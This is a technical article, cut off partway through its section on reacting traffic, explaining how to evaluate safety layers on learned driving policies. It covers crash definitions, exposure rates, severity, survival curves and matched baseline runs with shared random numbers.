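# Evaluating safety layers on learned driving policies: crashes, overrides and matched baselines

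## What a safety layer does and what its evaluation has to show

A safety layer, also called a shield or safety filter, checks each action that a learned driving policy proposes before the vehicle carries it out. The policy is a program trained to choose the vehicle's next action from what it observes, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The safety layer lets an action through unchanged if it looks safe and otherwise substitutes another, often braking.

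People build safety layers because a learned policy can drive well almost all the time and still fail badly outside the conditions it was trained in. An evaluation has to establish how many crashes the layer prevents. That depends on what the same policy would have done without the layer, which no log of the protected vehicle contains.

### Policies, episodes and a simulated highway

Most of the policies in this literature come from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. In the usual setup, described in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a program takes an action, its environment returns a reward and an observation of the new state, and over many episodes the program learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can. In driving, an episode is one simulated drive, from a starting state until a crash, the goal or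 a time limit. Designers normally penalize crashes, but a penalty only discourages them. Even a fully trained policy that always takes the action it rates highest may choose an unsafe one.

Researchers often run such episodes in highway-env, an open-source simulator. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page gives the default settings: a straight road with four lanes and 50 other vehicles, episodes of up to 40 seconds, and one decision per second. The other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. The policy earns more reward the faster it drives between 20 and 30 metres per second, and loses reward when it hits something.

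At each decision the policy picks one of five actions, which the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page lists as LANE_LEFT, LANE_RIGHT, FASTER, SLOWER and IDLE. These only set a target lane and speed, and simpler controllers steer and accelerate the car. The simulator treats an unavailable action as IDLE, and SLOWER is unavailable to a car already at its minimum speed. If a safety layer replaces IDLE with SLOWER at that speed, the count of interventions goes up but the drive doesn't change.

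### One time step

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, break a safety filter into a monitor that scores the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when to switch. Write s for the current state, a for the action that the policy proposes, and Δ(s, a) for the margin that the monitor computes. The usual rule is then:

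- if Δ(s, a) is greater than a fixed minimum, execute a;
- otherwise, execute the backup action that the fallback policy gives for s.

Each time step at which the layer replaces the proposed action is one override.

The monitor has to look further ahead than the next step. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The policy proposes to keep the car's speed, which would move it to position 5 without a collision. But from position 5, even braking leads to a collision within two steps. The layer therefore blocks the proposal and allows only braking.

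Rieder and colleagues sort states into four classes by risk. In a safe state, every action carries an acceptably low risk. In a critical state, like the one above, only some actions do. In a dangerous state, no violation has happened yet but every action is too risky, so their layer permits only the least risky one. In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened.

The safety test can also tighten during a drive. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives each highway-env episode a risk budget, where risk rises as the car gets closer to other vehicles. At every step, the safety layer divides the remaining budget by the remaining steps to set a risk threshold, then lowers it in dense or fast-changing traffic. The layer replaces any action whose risk exceeds the threshold with a backup action chosen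 for its low predicted proximity risk. Without the traffic adjustment, a budget of 4 units over 40 steps would initially allow 0.1 units per step. If the first 20 steps used 3 units, the threshold would fall to 0.05, and the layer would block actions it would have allowed earlier.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Safety layers differ in how they change the action. The standard terms come from *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey that sorts 47 papers into action masking, action replacement and action projection. Its list of driving applications has seven entries under replacement, six under masking and five under projection.

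Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If another car is alongside in the left lane, the mask removes LANE_LEFT, and the policy selects the highest-ranked of the four remaining actions. Masking is easy to add when the learning algorithm already accepts a list of forbidden actions, but can be awkward otherwise.

Replacement lets the policy choose an action and then corrects it if it is unsafe. If the policy chooses LANE_LEFT into the occupied lane, for example, the car executes SLOWER instead. Layers differ in what they substitute. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) includes two versions among its comparison methods. One takes the safe action that the policy ranks highest, and the other hands control to a rule-based driver that uses the Intelligent Driver Model. The first stays close to the policy's preferred action, while the second may drive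 quite differently, so two layers with identical safety checks can produce different driving.

Projection suits continuous controls such as steering angle and speed. The layer computes the safe action nearest to the proposed one, so it reduces a slightly excessive steering command only slightly. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) applies this method to a simulated racing car. The filter considers three emergency stops, with the wheels straight, full left or full right, and measures the clearance to the track boundary along the best one. It then applies the action closest to the policy's that keeps this clearance from shrinking by more than a set percentage per step, which ranges from 8% on the most cautious setting to 55% on the most permissive.

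The name of Tomashevskiy's Constraint Projection Safety Shield can mislead. The method projects the risk budget, but it replaces the action rather than projecting it.

Whether a safety layer masks, replaces or projects actions affects what an evaluator can count. Under masking, the policy never proposes a forbidden action, so the evaluator has no blocked proposals to record without also checking what the policy would have picked from the full list. For replacement and projection, Krasowski and colleagues reported the share of steps at which the layer altered the action, but for masking they had to use the size of the permitted action set. Both figures are called "intervention rate", although they measure different things.

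### Where the idea came from

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, taking the idea from earlier work on enforcing safety properties in running software. It describes a preemptive shield, which corresponds to masking, and a post-posed shield, which corrects an action after the policy has chosen it. Both come from the same calculation. The designer writes down what must never happen and supplies a simplified model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm then treats driving as a game against that environment and works out the states from which the car can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the car in those states.

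In one of their tests, a car circles a block clockwise in a 480-by-480-pixel world, moving 3 pixels per step and turning at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield's only input is whether a wall lies within 60 pixels and on which side. The car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, so a car heading straight at a wall 60 pixels away can still turn with room to spare. The shielded learner never crashed, while the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

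The demonstration was convincing, but it is weak evidence of how many crashes a safety layer prevents on a finished policy. The world had no other traffic. The two learners also trained separately, one with the shield and one without, and ended up with different policies, so we can't tell how often the shielded learner's final policy would have hit a wall without the shield.

### Why a guarantee still needs a test

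Shields of this kind come with a proof, but the proof applies to a model, so counting crashes is still necessary. Könighofer and colleagues, several of them early developers of shielding, say that if the model misses something relevant to safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

Assumptions about other vehicles are the most obvious weak point. A layer that predicts traffic with the Intelligent Driver Model will be right in highway-env because the simulated cars follow that model, but human drivers do not. Many proofs also establish only what Krasowski and colleagues call legal safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by another road user does not count as a violation, so a car can be hit from behind without breaking its guarantee.

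The shield also depends on sensing. It keeps the car out of any state that its model marks as a collision, but it cannot ensure that a vision system has recognised the object ahead.

Tomashevskiy's proof also explicitly assumes that, in every state the vehicle meets, some available action stays under the risk threshold. A car with a lorry braking in front, another close behind and both neighbouring lanes full may have no such action. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem only bounds an estimate of proximity risk at each step, so it does not rule out crashes. In his highway-v0 experiments, the average collision rate fell from 0.0855 to 0.0051 when he added the layer to the same learned policy.

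Borquez and Fisac tested what happens when an assumption fails. Their racing policy had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, and they ran it on three harder tracks with sharp corners and right turns. Without a filter, it crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With the filter, it crashed in none, on any setting, as the theory predicts, since the filter used the simulator's own physics. They then lowered the tyre friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without updating the filter. The policy crashed in all 60 laps without a filter, in 10 with the most permissive filter, and in none with the most cautious one. The guarantee no longer held for either filter, so it took test laps to show how well each one worked. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary, but this seems the clearest recent case for testing a layer that has a proof behind it.

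### No crashes and forty blocked actions

Suppose an evaluation reports that a policy with a safety layer drove 100 episodes with no crashes and 40 blocked actions. At least three quite different layers would produce the same report, so it doesn't show that the layer prevented 40 crashes.

The layer may have prevented many crashes. Perhaps the policy alone would have crashed in, say, 15 of those 100 episodes, and the 40 overrides came in the seconds before those crashes would have happened. Or the layer may have prevented none, because the policy would have completed all 100 drives anyway and the layer stepped in during close encounters that the policy was about to resolve by itself, perhaps by braking one step later. Or the layer may have interfered needlessly, braking on open road for cars that posed no threat and cancelling lane changes that had plenty of room.

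Carefully designed safety checks normally block some actions needlessly. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a provably safe check must never pass an unsafe action, so it may reject safe ones it cannot verify. A vehicle can also avoid crashes by abandoning its task. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) added a check to a policy that merges a car into a platoon, a line of automated vehicles travelling together. The check allowed a lane change only if the time to collision was at least two seconds. Collision rates fell below 0.001, but the manoeuvres that had previously ended in collisions were abandoned instead.

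We need three quantities to tell these cases apart. The first is the crash rate, along with the exposure, which is the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. Zero crashes in 10 episodes is a much weaker result than zero in 10,000. The second is the number of overrides and where they occurred. In highway-env's default setting, 40 overrides could all come from a single episode in which the layer replaced every decision. The third is the result of the unshielded policy, which has the same weights but no safety layer, on matched episodes with the same starting state, traffic and random draws. Without that result, we can't know how many crashes there were to prevent.

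Published evaluations often report only some of this information. Tomashevskiy runs the same policy with and without the layer, but doesn't report override counts, the number of episodes or the denominator of the collision rate. Borquez and Fisac report the number of laps and include an unfiltered baseline, but don't report override counts.

A study of small delivery drones gives a fuller set of figures. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested a layer that could override the drones' speed choices when satellite positioning became unreliable. They ran 100 episodes per configuration and recorded override rates alongside near mid-air collisions, defined as two aircraft passing within 100 metres. On the most pessimistic setting, with positioning only slightly degraded, the layer overrode close to 100% of decisions,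 but the rate of near collisions was statistically indistinguishable from that of the unfiltered policy. With perfect positioning, the unfiltered policy had only about two near collisions per 100 episodes, so there was very little to prevent. In another configuration, which put the most weight on how fast two drones were closing, the layer did worse than no filter. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the layer judging safety one second ahead and repeatedly interrupting avoidance manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over several steps.

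## Defining a crash and the exposure it is divided by

Zongo and Wei chose 100 metres as the limit for a near collision between drones. A limit of 50 metres would have given fewer failures and might have changed the ranking of their filters. Anyone testing a driving policy similarly has to decide what counts as a crash, what to divide the crashes by, and how to treat episodes that end some other way. It is best to make these decisions before the first run, because once the results are in, it is easy to choose the definition that makes the safety layer look best.

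### Contact, fault and leaving the road

Under the simplest rule, the simulator puts a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each vehicle and records a collision when two boxes overlap. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies this rule. *FlashDrive* (2026), a paper on making driving models run faster, uses the AlpaSim simulator and marks an episode as a collision if any front, rear or side contact occurs during it. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) also uses AlpaSim, but its at-fault collision rate includes only front and side contacts. If another vehicle hits the car from behind, the contact therefore raises the collision rate in *FlashDrive* but not the at-fault rate in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*.

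This choice can decide the result. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a driving policy by self-play, in which copies of a policy learn by driving among one another. Both versions had the same reward, but training also kept one version's behavior close to that in 30 minutes of recorded human driving. The researchers then ran both on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

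| What counts as a failure | Self-play alone | With human data | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.33 |
| Any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.74 |
| Any collision, road exit or missed goal | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0.97 |

The policy with human data left the road in 1.4% of episodes, compared with 0.6% for the other policy, which cancelled its advantage in collisions. Someone who read only the top row would think the human data had removed two thirds of the danger.

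Their rule puts the tested car at fault if the other vehicle is ahead at the moment of impact and the tested car is moving towards it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer set of rules. A car standing still is not at fault. A moving car is at fault if it hits a stationary vehicle, or if it hits a vehicle it is closing in on inside a 60-degree cone ahead. In other side and rear contacts, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts as its fault.

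These rules make sense for judging a driver, but they can hide harm that a safety layer does. Suppose the layer brakes to a standstill on a clear motorway and a lorry hits the car from behind. The car was stationary, so the crash doesn't count towards the at-fault rate, even though the layer caused it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic, likewise assigns fault to the other vehicle whenever the automated one has stopped.

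Some rear-end collisions should still be treated separately, because replayed traffic cannot react. A car that brakes earlier than the recorded driver did may be hit from behind by a vehicle that would have slowed down in reality. Counting these collisions is unfair to a safety layer that brakes often. It seems best to use traffic that reacts, count every contact in the main result, and record fault in a separate column.

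Road exits also need their own column, because a layer that checks only the distance to other vehicles cannot prevent them and may cause some by swerving. Published categories often mix crashes with other events. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports a "static" infraction rate, which combines lane exits with collisions with fixed objects, and a "dynamic" one, which combines red-light violations and missed stop signs with collisions with road users. These categories help diagnose steering and braking errors, but neither is a crash rate.

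### How hard the crash was

A scraped bumper and a fatal impact each count as one crash, so the evaluator also needs a measure of severity. The usual one is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact. Cornelisse and colleagues calculate it as

Δv = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × (1 + e) × u,

where m₁ is the mass of the tested car, m₂ the mass of the other vehicle, u the speed at which they close along the line between their centres, and e = 0.1 an allowance for rebound. For two cars of equal mass closing at 10 m/s, Δv is 5.5 m/s, or about 12 mph. In their test, 23.3% of the at-fault collisions under self-play alone exceeded 15 mph, the level above which they say the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With human data, the figure was 2.0%.

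Severity matters for safety layers because braking too late to avoid a crash can still halve the impact speed, and that reduction is not reflected in a crash count. The car's own speed at impact is a poor substitute for delta-v, since a car moving at 25 m/s that touches another moving at 24 m/s in the same direction has a very mild collision.

On real roads, a severity threshold can cut the crash count by almost half. Waymo, the robotaxi company, says that in 43% of the collisions it reported under US federal rules, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives a crash rate per mile 68% below that of human drivers, but includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. NHTSA, the US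 road-safety regulator, has added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles, so counts from before and after that change don't cover the same events.

### Crashes per episode, per step and per kilometre

Suppose a policy has the same chance p of crashing at every step. Its chance of crashing at some point in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A policy with a 0.002 probability of crashing at each step has a 7.7% chance of crashing in a 40-step episode and a 55% chance in a 400-step episode. The risk per step is the same in both cases, so a crash rate per episode is hard to interpret without the episode length.

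A rate per step also needs to be reported with the duration of a step. Episodes last up to 40 seconds in both highway-env's default setting and *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, but highway-env uses 40 steps of one second and the paper uses 320 steps of an eighth of a second. A crash chance of 0.002 per step would give a crash chance per episode of 7.7% in highway-env and 47% in the paper.

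Real crash chances also change during an episode, so the formula is not a sound way to convert results from one episode length to another. In *CCFM*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared programs that steer another vehicle into conflict with the tested car, and ran three of them for both 8 and 20 seconds on the same dataset. The third column below shows how the collision rates would have risen if the crash chance had stayed constant.

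| Program | 8 seconds | 20 seconds, if constant | 20 seconds, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDiff | 4.0% | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 53% | 26.1% |
| CCFM | 46.4% | 79% | 59.9% |

With SAFE-SIM, the extra 12 seconds added almost no crashes, so dividing by time would make the longer test look much safer.

Distance matters because safety layers tend to slow the car down. In 100 episodes of 40 seconds each, a car might average 25 m/s and crash 8 times without the layer, and average 20 m/s and crash 6 times with it. Ignoring the distance lost to crashes, the car drives 100 km without the layer and 80 km with it. Crashes fall by 25% per episode but by only 6% per kilometre, from 0.080 to 0.075, so most of the apparent gain comes from driving a shorter distance.

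If the episode has a fixed route instead of a fixed duration, slowing down distorts the collision rate per step by adding steps. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the average episode took 38 steps under self-play alone and 64 with human data. If those averages apply to the collision tests, the collision rates of 2.7% per episode under self-play alone and 2.0% with human data become about 0.71 and 0.31 collisions per 1,000 steps. The ratio of the second rate to the first drops from 0.74 to 0.44, although both policies drove to the same destinations.

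*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports all three rates: the percentage of episodes with a collision, collisions per 1,000 steps and collisions per kilometre. For a safety layer, the share of episodes with a crash is the most natural main result, because each starting state then counts once with the layer and once without it. It should be reported with the time limit, the step duration and the rate per kilometre.

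These rates can't be assumed to hold in other traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policies with human data on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. To estimate a rate on the road from a test on selected scenes, we need to know how often such scenes occur. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) estimates this from driving data, as the expected number of encounters of each kind per hour. If a car met two cut-ins an hour and crashed in one out of every 10,000, cut-ins would cause one crash per 5,000 hours. A test made up entirely of cut-ins can measure how often the car crashes per cut-in, but not how many cut-ins it meets per hour.

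### When a crash ends the episode

In most of these simulators, a crash ends the episode. The unshielded policy crashes more, so it runs for fewer steps, and its other totals cannot be compared with the shielded policy's.

Suppose the crash chance per step, p, is 0.002 without the layer and 0.0005 with it, and each episode is limited to 400 steps. The expected length of an episode is (1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰) / p, which gives about 276 steps without the layer and 363 with it. Now suppose the car brakes hard once every 100 steps in both cases. Over 1,000 episodes, it will brake hard about 2,760 times without the layer and 3,630 times with it. Longer episodes account for the whole 32% increase, which could be mistaken for the layer making the car brake hard more often.

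Dividing by steps solves this example, but not every case. The later steps of an episode may be harder than the early ones, and the unshielded policy reaches them only in episodes where it didn't crash, which are probably the easier ones. A cleaner comparison counts hard brakes in each pair of episodes only up to the step where the first of the two ends.

Scores that combine crashes with progress have a related problem. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used benchmark score that sets progress to zero if the vehicle leaves the road or has an at-fault crash with another road user. After further training, one planner passed these checks about 11 percentage points more often, while its progress in the passing cases hardly changed. Its average progress score rose even though its plans became slower and shorter. A safety layer could raise a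 policy's progress score in the same way, so progress and crashes should be reported separately.

### Time-to-crash curves

A time-to-crash curve shows the share of episodes that have not yet crashed at each step, which a single rate leaves out. Some episodes end early without a crash, which makes this share harder to estimate. If a car reaches its goal at step 20, we don't know whether it would have crashed by step 40. Statisticians call such an episode censored. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts the episode as at risk until it ends and then removes it.

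In an example with ten episodes and a limit of 40 steps, one episode crashes at step 10, one reaches the goal at step 20, one crashes at step 30 and seven run to the limit. The survival curve falls to 9/10 after the first crash. At step 30, one of the eight episodes still running crashes, so the curve falls to 9/10 × 7/8, or 0.79. The estimated chance of a crash within 40 steps is therefore 21%, slightly more than the raw 2 in 10.

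Such curves also show whether a layer prevents crashes or only delays them. If the curves with and without the layer separate at step 10 and meet again at step 35, the layer delayed the crashes. An evaluation that stopped at step 20 would have counted them as prevented.

The method assumes that episodes that drop out were as likely to crash later as those that remain. A time limit shared by all episodes satisfies this assumption. Reaching the goal may not, because fast cars arrive early and may also take more risks. A road exit clearly doesn't, since a car that leaves the road was already in trouble. In *Grounding What Shapes the Plan*, the measured interval stops at the first collision of any kind or the first road exit, so a car that leaves the road at step 15 can't record a collision at step 30. A layer that prevented only road exits could therefore increase the number of collisions with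 other vehicles. It helps to draw one curve for all bad endings combined before drawing one for each type.

### Substitutes for crashes

A good policy may crash too rarely for crash counts to be useful, so evaluators instead measure how close the car came to crashing. One study of adaptive cruise control, discussed again under driving performance, had no collisions in any arm.

The most common measure is time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. But a car 3 metres behind a lorry at the same speed has no time to collision, because the gap isn't closing, even though it will crash if the lorry brakes.

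Low times to collision are also common in ordinary driving, where most of them don't indicate an imminent crash. To help pick difficult scenes from recorded traffic, Distelzweig and colleagues counted the time steps on which time to collision fell below 3 seconds. They capped the count at 60 steps, or six seconds, and say they set their caps between the 75th and 90th percentiles. So in at least a tenth of these nine-second recordings, the recorded car's time to collision was below 3 seconds for six seconds or more.

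The minimum gap is simpler, but it ignores speed, and a 5-metre gap that is comfortable in a queue is alarming at motorway speed. It also depends on exposure, because a longer episode has more chances for a small gap. If a layer prevents an early crash, the car keeps driving and may have several more close encounters. Minimum gaps shrank in one highway-env study, discussed in the section on writing the report.

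Margin violations count the steps on which the car is closer than some safe distance, which usually depends on speed. A cautious formula for that distance will flag many harmless steps, and a simple count treats a shortfall of 10 centimetres like one of 10 metres. Pass marks can hide differences in comfort too. In the benchmark Zhu and colleagues studied, the comfort check failed in only 0.14% of evaluations, so it could hardly separate smooth plans from jerky ones. They recommend continuous measurements alongside thresholds. For a safety layer, that means recording how small the margin became as well as how often it fell below the limit.

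### Measures that the layer itself enforces

A substitute measure favours the safety layer if the layer uses that same measure to choose actions. The platoon-joining check described earlier blocked any lane change with a time to collision under two seconds. If an evaluator then counted lane changes that began below that threshold, the protected policy would score zero by construction, which would show only that the check was running.

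*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* has a partial version of this problem. On the expressway, its reported reward per step is

½ × (speed / desired speed) + ¼ × R₁ + ¼ × R₂,

with a large deduction for a collision. R₁ and R₂ equal 1 when the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead in its own lane and in the neighbouring lane. The method uses the same safe-distance rules to decide which actions to allow, so up to half of the reward is for obeying its own filter. Plain reinforcement learning, one of the comparison methods, has no such filter. In this case the main conclusion doesn't rest on the reward, because the paper also gives collision-free rates, which in ordinary two-lane traffic were 100% for the full method and 8.6% for plain reinforcement learning. If both had been near 100%, the difference in reward would have been weak evidence of safety.

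Optimizing one measure can make others worse. Zhu and colleagues found that one planner's benchmark score rose from 0.863 to 0.905 after reinforcement learning on that score, while its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802. A safety layer optimizes for its own margin at every step, and Zongo and Wei's closing-speed setting shows that the result can be worse than using no filter.

A better substitute is a measure that the layer doesn't compute. If the layer enforces a following distance, the evaluator could measure how hard the car later has to brake, using the simulator's true positions instead of the layer's own estimates. The evaluator should also check that the substitute predicts crashes, for example by running the unshielded policy in traffic dense enough to produce some and seeing whether the episodes with the worst values are the ones that end in a collision.

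### Timeouts, hopeless starts and simulator faults

An episode that reaches its time limit counts in the denominator of the crash rate, but not as a crash. If the car was supposed to reach a goal, the report should also give the number of timeouts, because a layer that keeps the car parked could avoid every crash without ever reaching the goal. In the motorway-exit test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, the version that hands control to a rule-based driver was collision-free in 97.8% of episodes but completed the exit in only 0.1%.

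Some crashes are unavoidable from the first step. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs about 33 metres to stop. If the simulator starts it 15 metres from a stationary vehicle with both neighbouring lanes blocked, no layer can prevent the crash. Counting these crashes makes the layer's relative effect look smaller. Suppose a crash is unavoidable in 20 of 1,000 starts, and the policy crashes 60 times without the layer and 30 times with it. The layer halves total crashes but cuts avoidable ones from 40 to 10.

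Evaluators should decide which crashes count as unavoidable before the experiment rather than after seeing which ones the layer failed to prevent. The rule should depend only on the starting state, for example on whether full braking or any available swerve avoids a collision. Evaluators should report the results both with and without the starts excluded as unavoidable.

The United Nations rules on automated lane keeping set a looser standard, forbidding collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulation shows that a skilled and attentive human driver could have avoided it. de Gelder and Op den Camp point out that such simulations involve chance, so they give each scenario a crash probability instead of a yes or no. Judging by what a human could prevent suits a regulator, but a test of a safety layer should also count crashes that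 a human couldn't prevent, because the layer may react faster than any human.

Deliberately hostile traffic makes the problem worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions. But the collision rate was 51.6% with one planner and 36.1% with another, which suggests that a fair number were avoidable.

The simulator can also produce false crashes. Cornelisse and colleagues tested theirs by replaying recorded human driving. With continuous controls, it registered no collisions but reported a road exit in 0.8% of episodes. When they rounded the controls to the discrete steps their policies use, collisions rose to 0.4% and road exits to 1.2%. These false-alarm rates are large compared with the policies' own road-exit rates of 0.6% and 1.4%. Replaying known safe drives first is an easy way to find out how many false alarms to expect.

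When a run fails for technical reasons, the evaluator should repeat it from the same starting state, or drop that state from both arms and report how many were lost. Zhu and colleagues, in one of their earlier comparisons, kept only the 286 scenes that both versions of a planner had completed; their main test had 288. But if the safety layer itself fails, for example because its calculation runs out of time in dense traffic, the episode should continue with whatever action the vehicle would really have taken, and any crash that follows should count. A car on the road would have had no protection at that moment.

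## Running the same policy without the layer on matched episodes

To get a matched baseline, an evaluator runs every scenario twice, with and without the safety layer, and keeps everything else the same. This takes some care, mostly because simulators use random numbers in ways that are easy to overlook.

### The procedure

The evaluator must first freeze the policy's weights and anything else that adapts while the car drives. For example, many reinforcement learning programs rescale their observations by a running average, and if that average keeps updating, the two arms gradually end up with different policies. If the policy picks its actions at random from learned probabilities, it should do so in both arms or in neither.

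The next step is to list the scenarios. Each scenario fixes the road, the starting positions and speeds, the rules the other vehicles follow, and the simulator's random seed. The developers must not have used these scenarios to tune the layer. If they tried ten braking thresholds on 50 scenarios and kept the best one, part of its success on those 50 is due to luck.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026) set a good example in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, although they compare whole driving policies instead of safety layers. They fixed the split between training, validation and test data for each study, and kept training scenes out of the tests run under changed conditions. Every policy drove the same routes with the same seeds, and the statistical tests compared results matched by seed and route.

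Playing the scenarios through once before the evaluation also helps, because some will not contain what they are supposed to. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tried 23 roadside objects for one set of tests in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two failed a check of their geometry. Another seven passed it but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started. In one of their traffic scenarios, the oncoming cars entered 0.45 seconds apart and hit one another before the tested car arrived. Faults like these affect runs both with and without the layer, so comparing the two won't reveal them.

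The evaluator then runs both arms on every scenario the same number of times, with the same simulator version and hardware. At each step, the log should record the action the policy proposed, the action the vehicle executed, and the positions and speeds of all vehicles. In the unshielded arm, the proposed and executed actions should always match. If they don't, some other protection, such as the simulator's own emergency braking, may still be on.

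Running the layer in the unshielded arm without letting it act is also useful, because the log then records where it would have stepped in.

The evaluator should rerun the baseline even if an earlier paper reports a score for it. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a component to an existing driving planner and tests it on 220 CARLA routes. The modified planner's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, averaged 96.52 over three training seeds. This is 0.18 points higher than the original planner's published score of 96.34, but 1.17 points higher than the 95.35 it scored when the researchers ran it themselves. Scores varied by about half a point between training seeds, so both gains are uncertain.

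A better control in the same paper was the original planner with matching extra training but without the new component. It averaged 95.58 over the same three seeds. A test of a safety layer also needs a control that lacks only the layer, which is easier to get because it requires no training.

### Unequal numbers of episodes

Suppose the unshielded policy crashes in 3 of 50 episodes and the shielded policy crashes in 0 of 10. It is tempting to report that the layer cut the crash rate from 6% to zero. But if the true crash rate is 6% and the layer does nothing, the chance of no crashes in 10 independent episodes is

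0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54.

A useless layer would therefore produce this perfect record more often than not.

Taking the ten shielded episodes from the same list of 50 scenarios hardly helps. With a useless layer, the same three scenarios would still end in a crash, and a random choice of ten would miss all three with probability

40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 ≈ 0.50.

If both arms run all 50 scenarios in a simulator that repeats exactly, and the layer has no effect on crashes, both arms will have three crashes every time. If the arms do differ, how much that difference can establish depends on the sample size, which a later section covers.

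Unequal counts often arise by accident. The evaluator may run fewer episodes with the layer because it is slow to compute, or may give both arms the same number of steps, forgetting that episodes last longer in the arm with fewer crashes. At the average lengths calculated earlier, 276 steps without the layer and 363 with it, 100,000 steps cover about 362 unshielded episodes but only 275 shielded ones. Stopping the shielded arm while it still has no crashes is worse, because the sample size then depends on the result.

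The smaller arm may also contain an easier mix of drives. Mallak and Maalouf found that moving a policy from rural to urban roads, or from day to night, lowered its performance by about 31%. Ten episodes with few night drives could look safer for that reason alone. Running every scenario in both arms removes this problem because both arms then have the same roads and lighting.

### Sharing random numbers

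Matching also makes the comparison more precise, because the two runs of a scenario share their luck. Let X be 1 if the unshielded run crashes and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the shielded run. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Suppose the policy crashes in 6% of scenarios without the layer and 3% with it. If the two arms use unrelated episodes, the covariance is zero and the variance is 0.0564 + 0.0291 = 0.0855. If the episodes match, and every scenario that ends in a crash with the layer also ends in one without it, the covariance is 0.0282 and the variance falls to 0.0291. The matched test then needs only about a third as many episodes for the same precision. Statisticians call this method common random numbers.

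Setting the same seed in both arms is not enough to match the episodes. In a simple simulator, the seed fixes a single sequence of random numbers that everything draws from in turn. Suppose the next two numbers are 0.82 and 0.07, and each new car enters the road at 20 + 10u metres per second, where u is the number it draws. Without the layer, the next car draws 0.82 and enters at 28.2 m/s. With the layer, the tested car has just braked, and a driver behind it draws 0.82 to decide whether to change lanes. The new car then draws 0.07 and enters at 20.7 m/s. Every later draw also shifts by one place, so from then on the two runs have different traffic, even in parts of the road that the braking could not have affected.

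Giving each source of randomness its own sequence prevents most of this. New arrivals, lane-change decisions and sensor noise should each have one. The policy also needs one if it chooses actions at random, and the layer needs one if it randomly samples possible futures. Even then, a vehicle that makes one extra draw shifts all its later draws. The safest design computes each number from the seed, the vehicle, the time step and the purpose of the draw, so vehicle 7 gets the same number at step 31 whatever happened before. Alternatively, the simulator can fix each vehicle's arrival time, preferred speed and other traits before the episode starts.

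### Traffic that reacts and traffic that cannot

Even if both arms use the same random numbers, traffic that reacts to the tested car will differ between the arms once the layer has acted. The car behind brakes or changes lanes, other cars respond, and 20 seconds later the tested car may have different cars around it.

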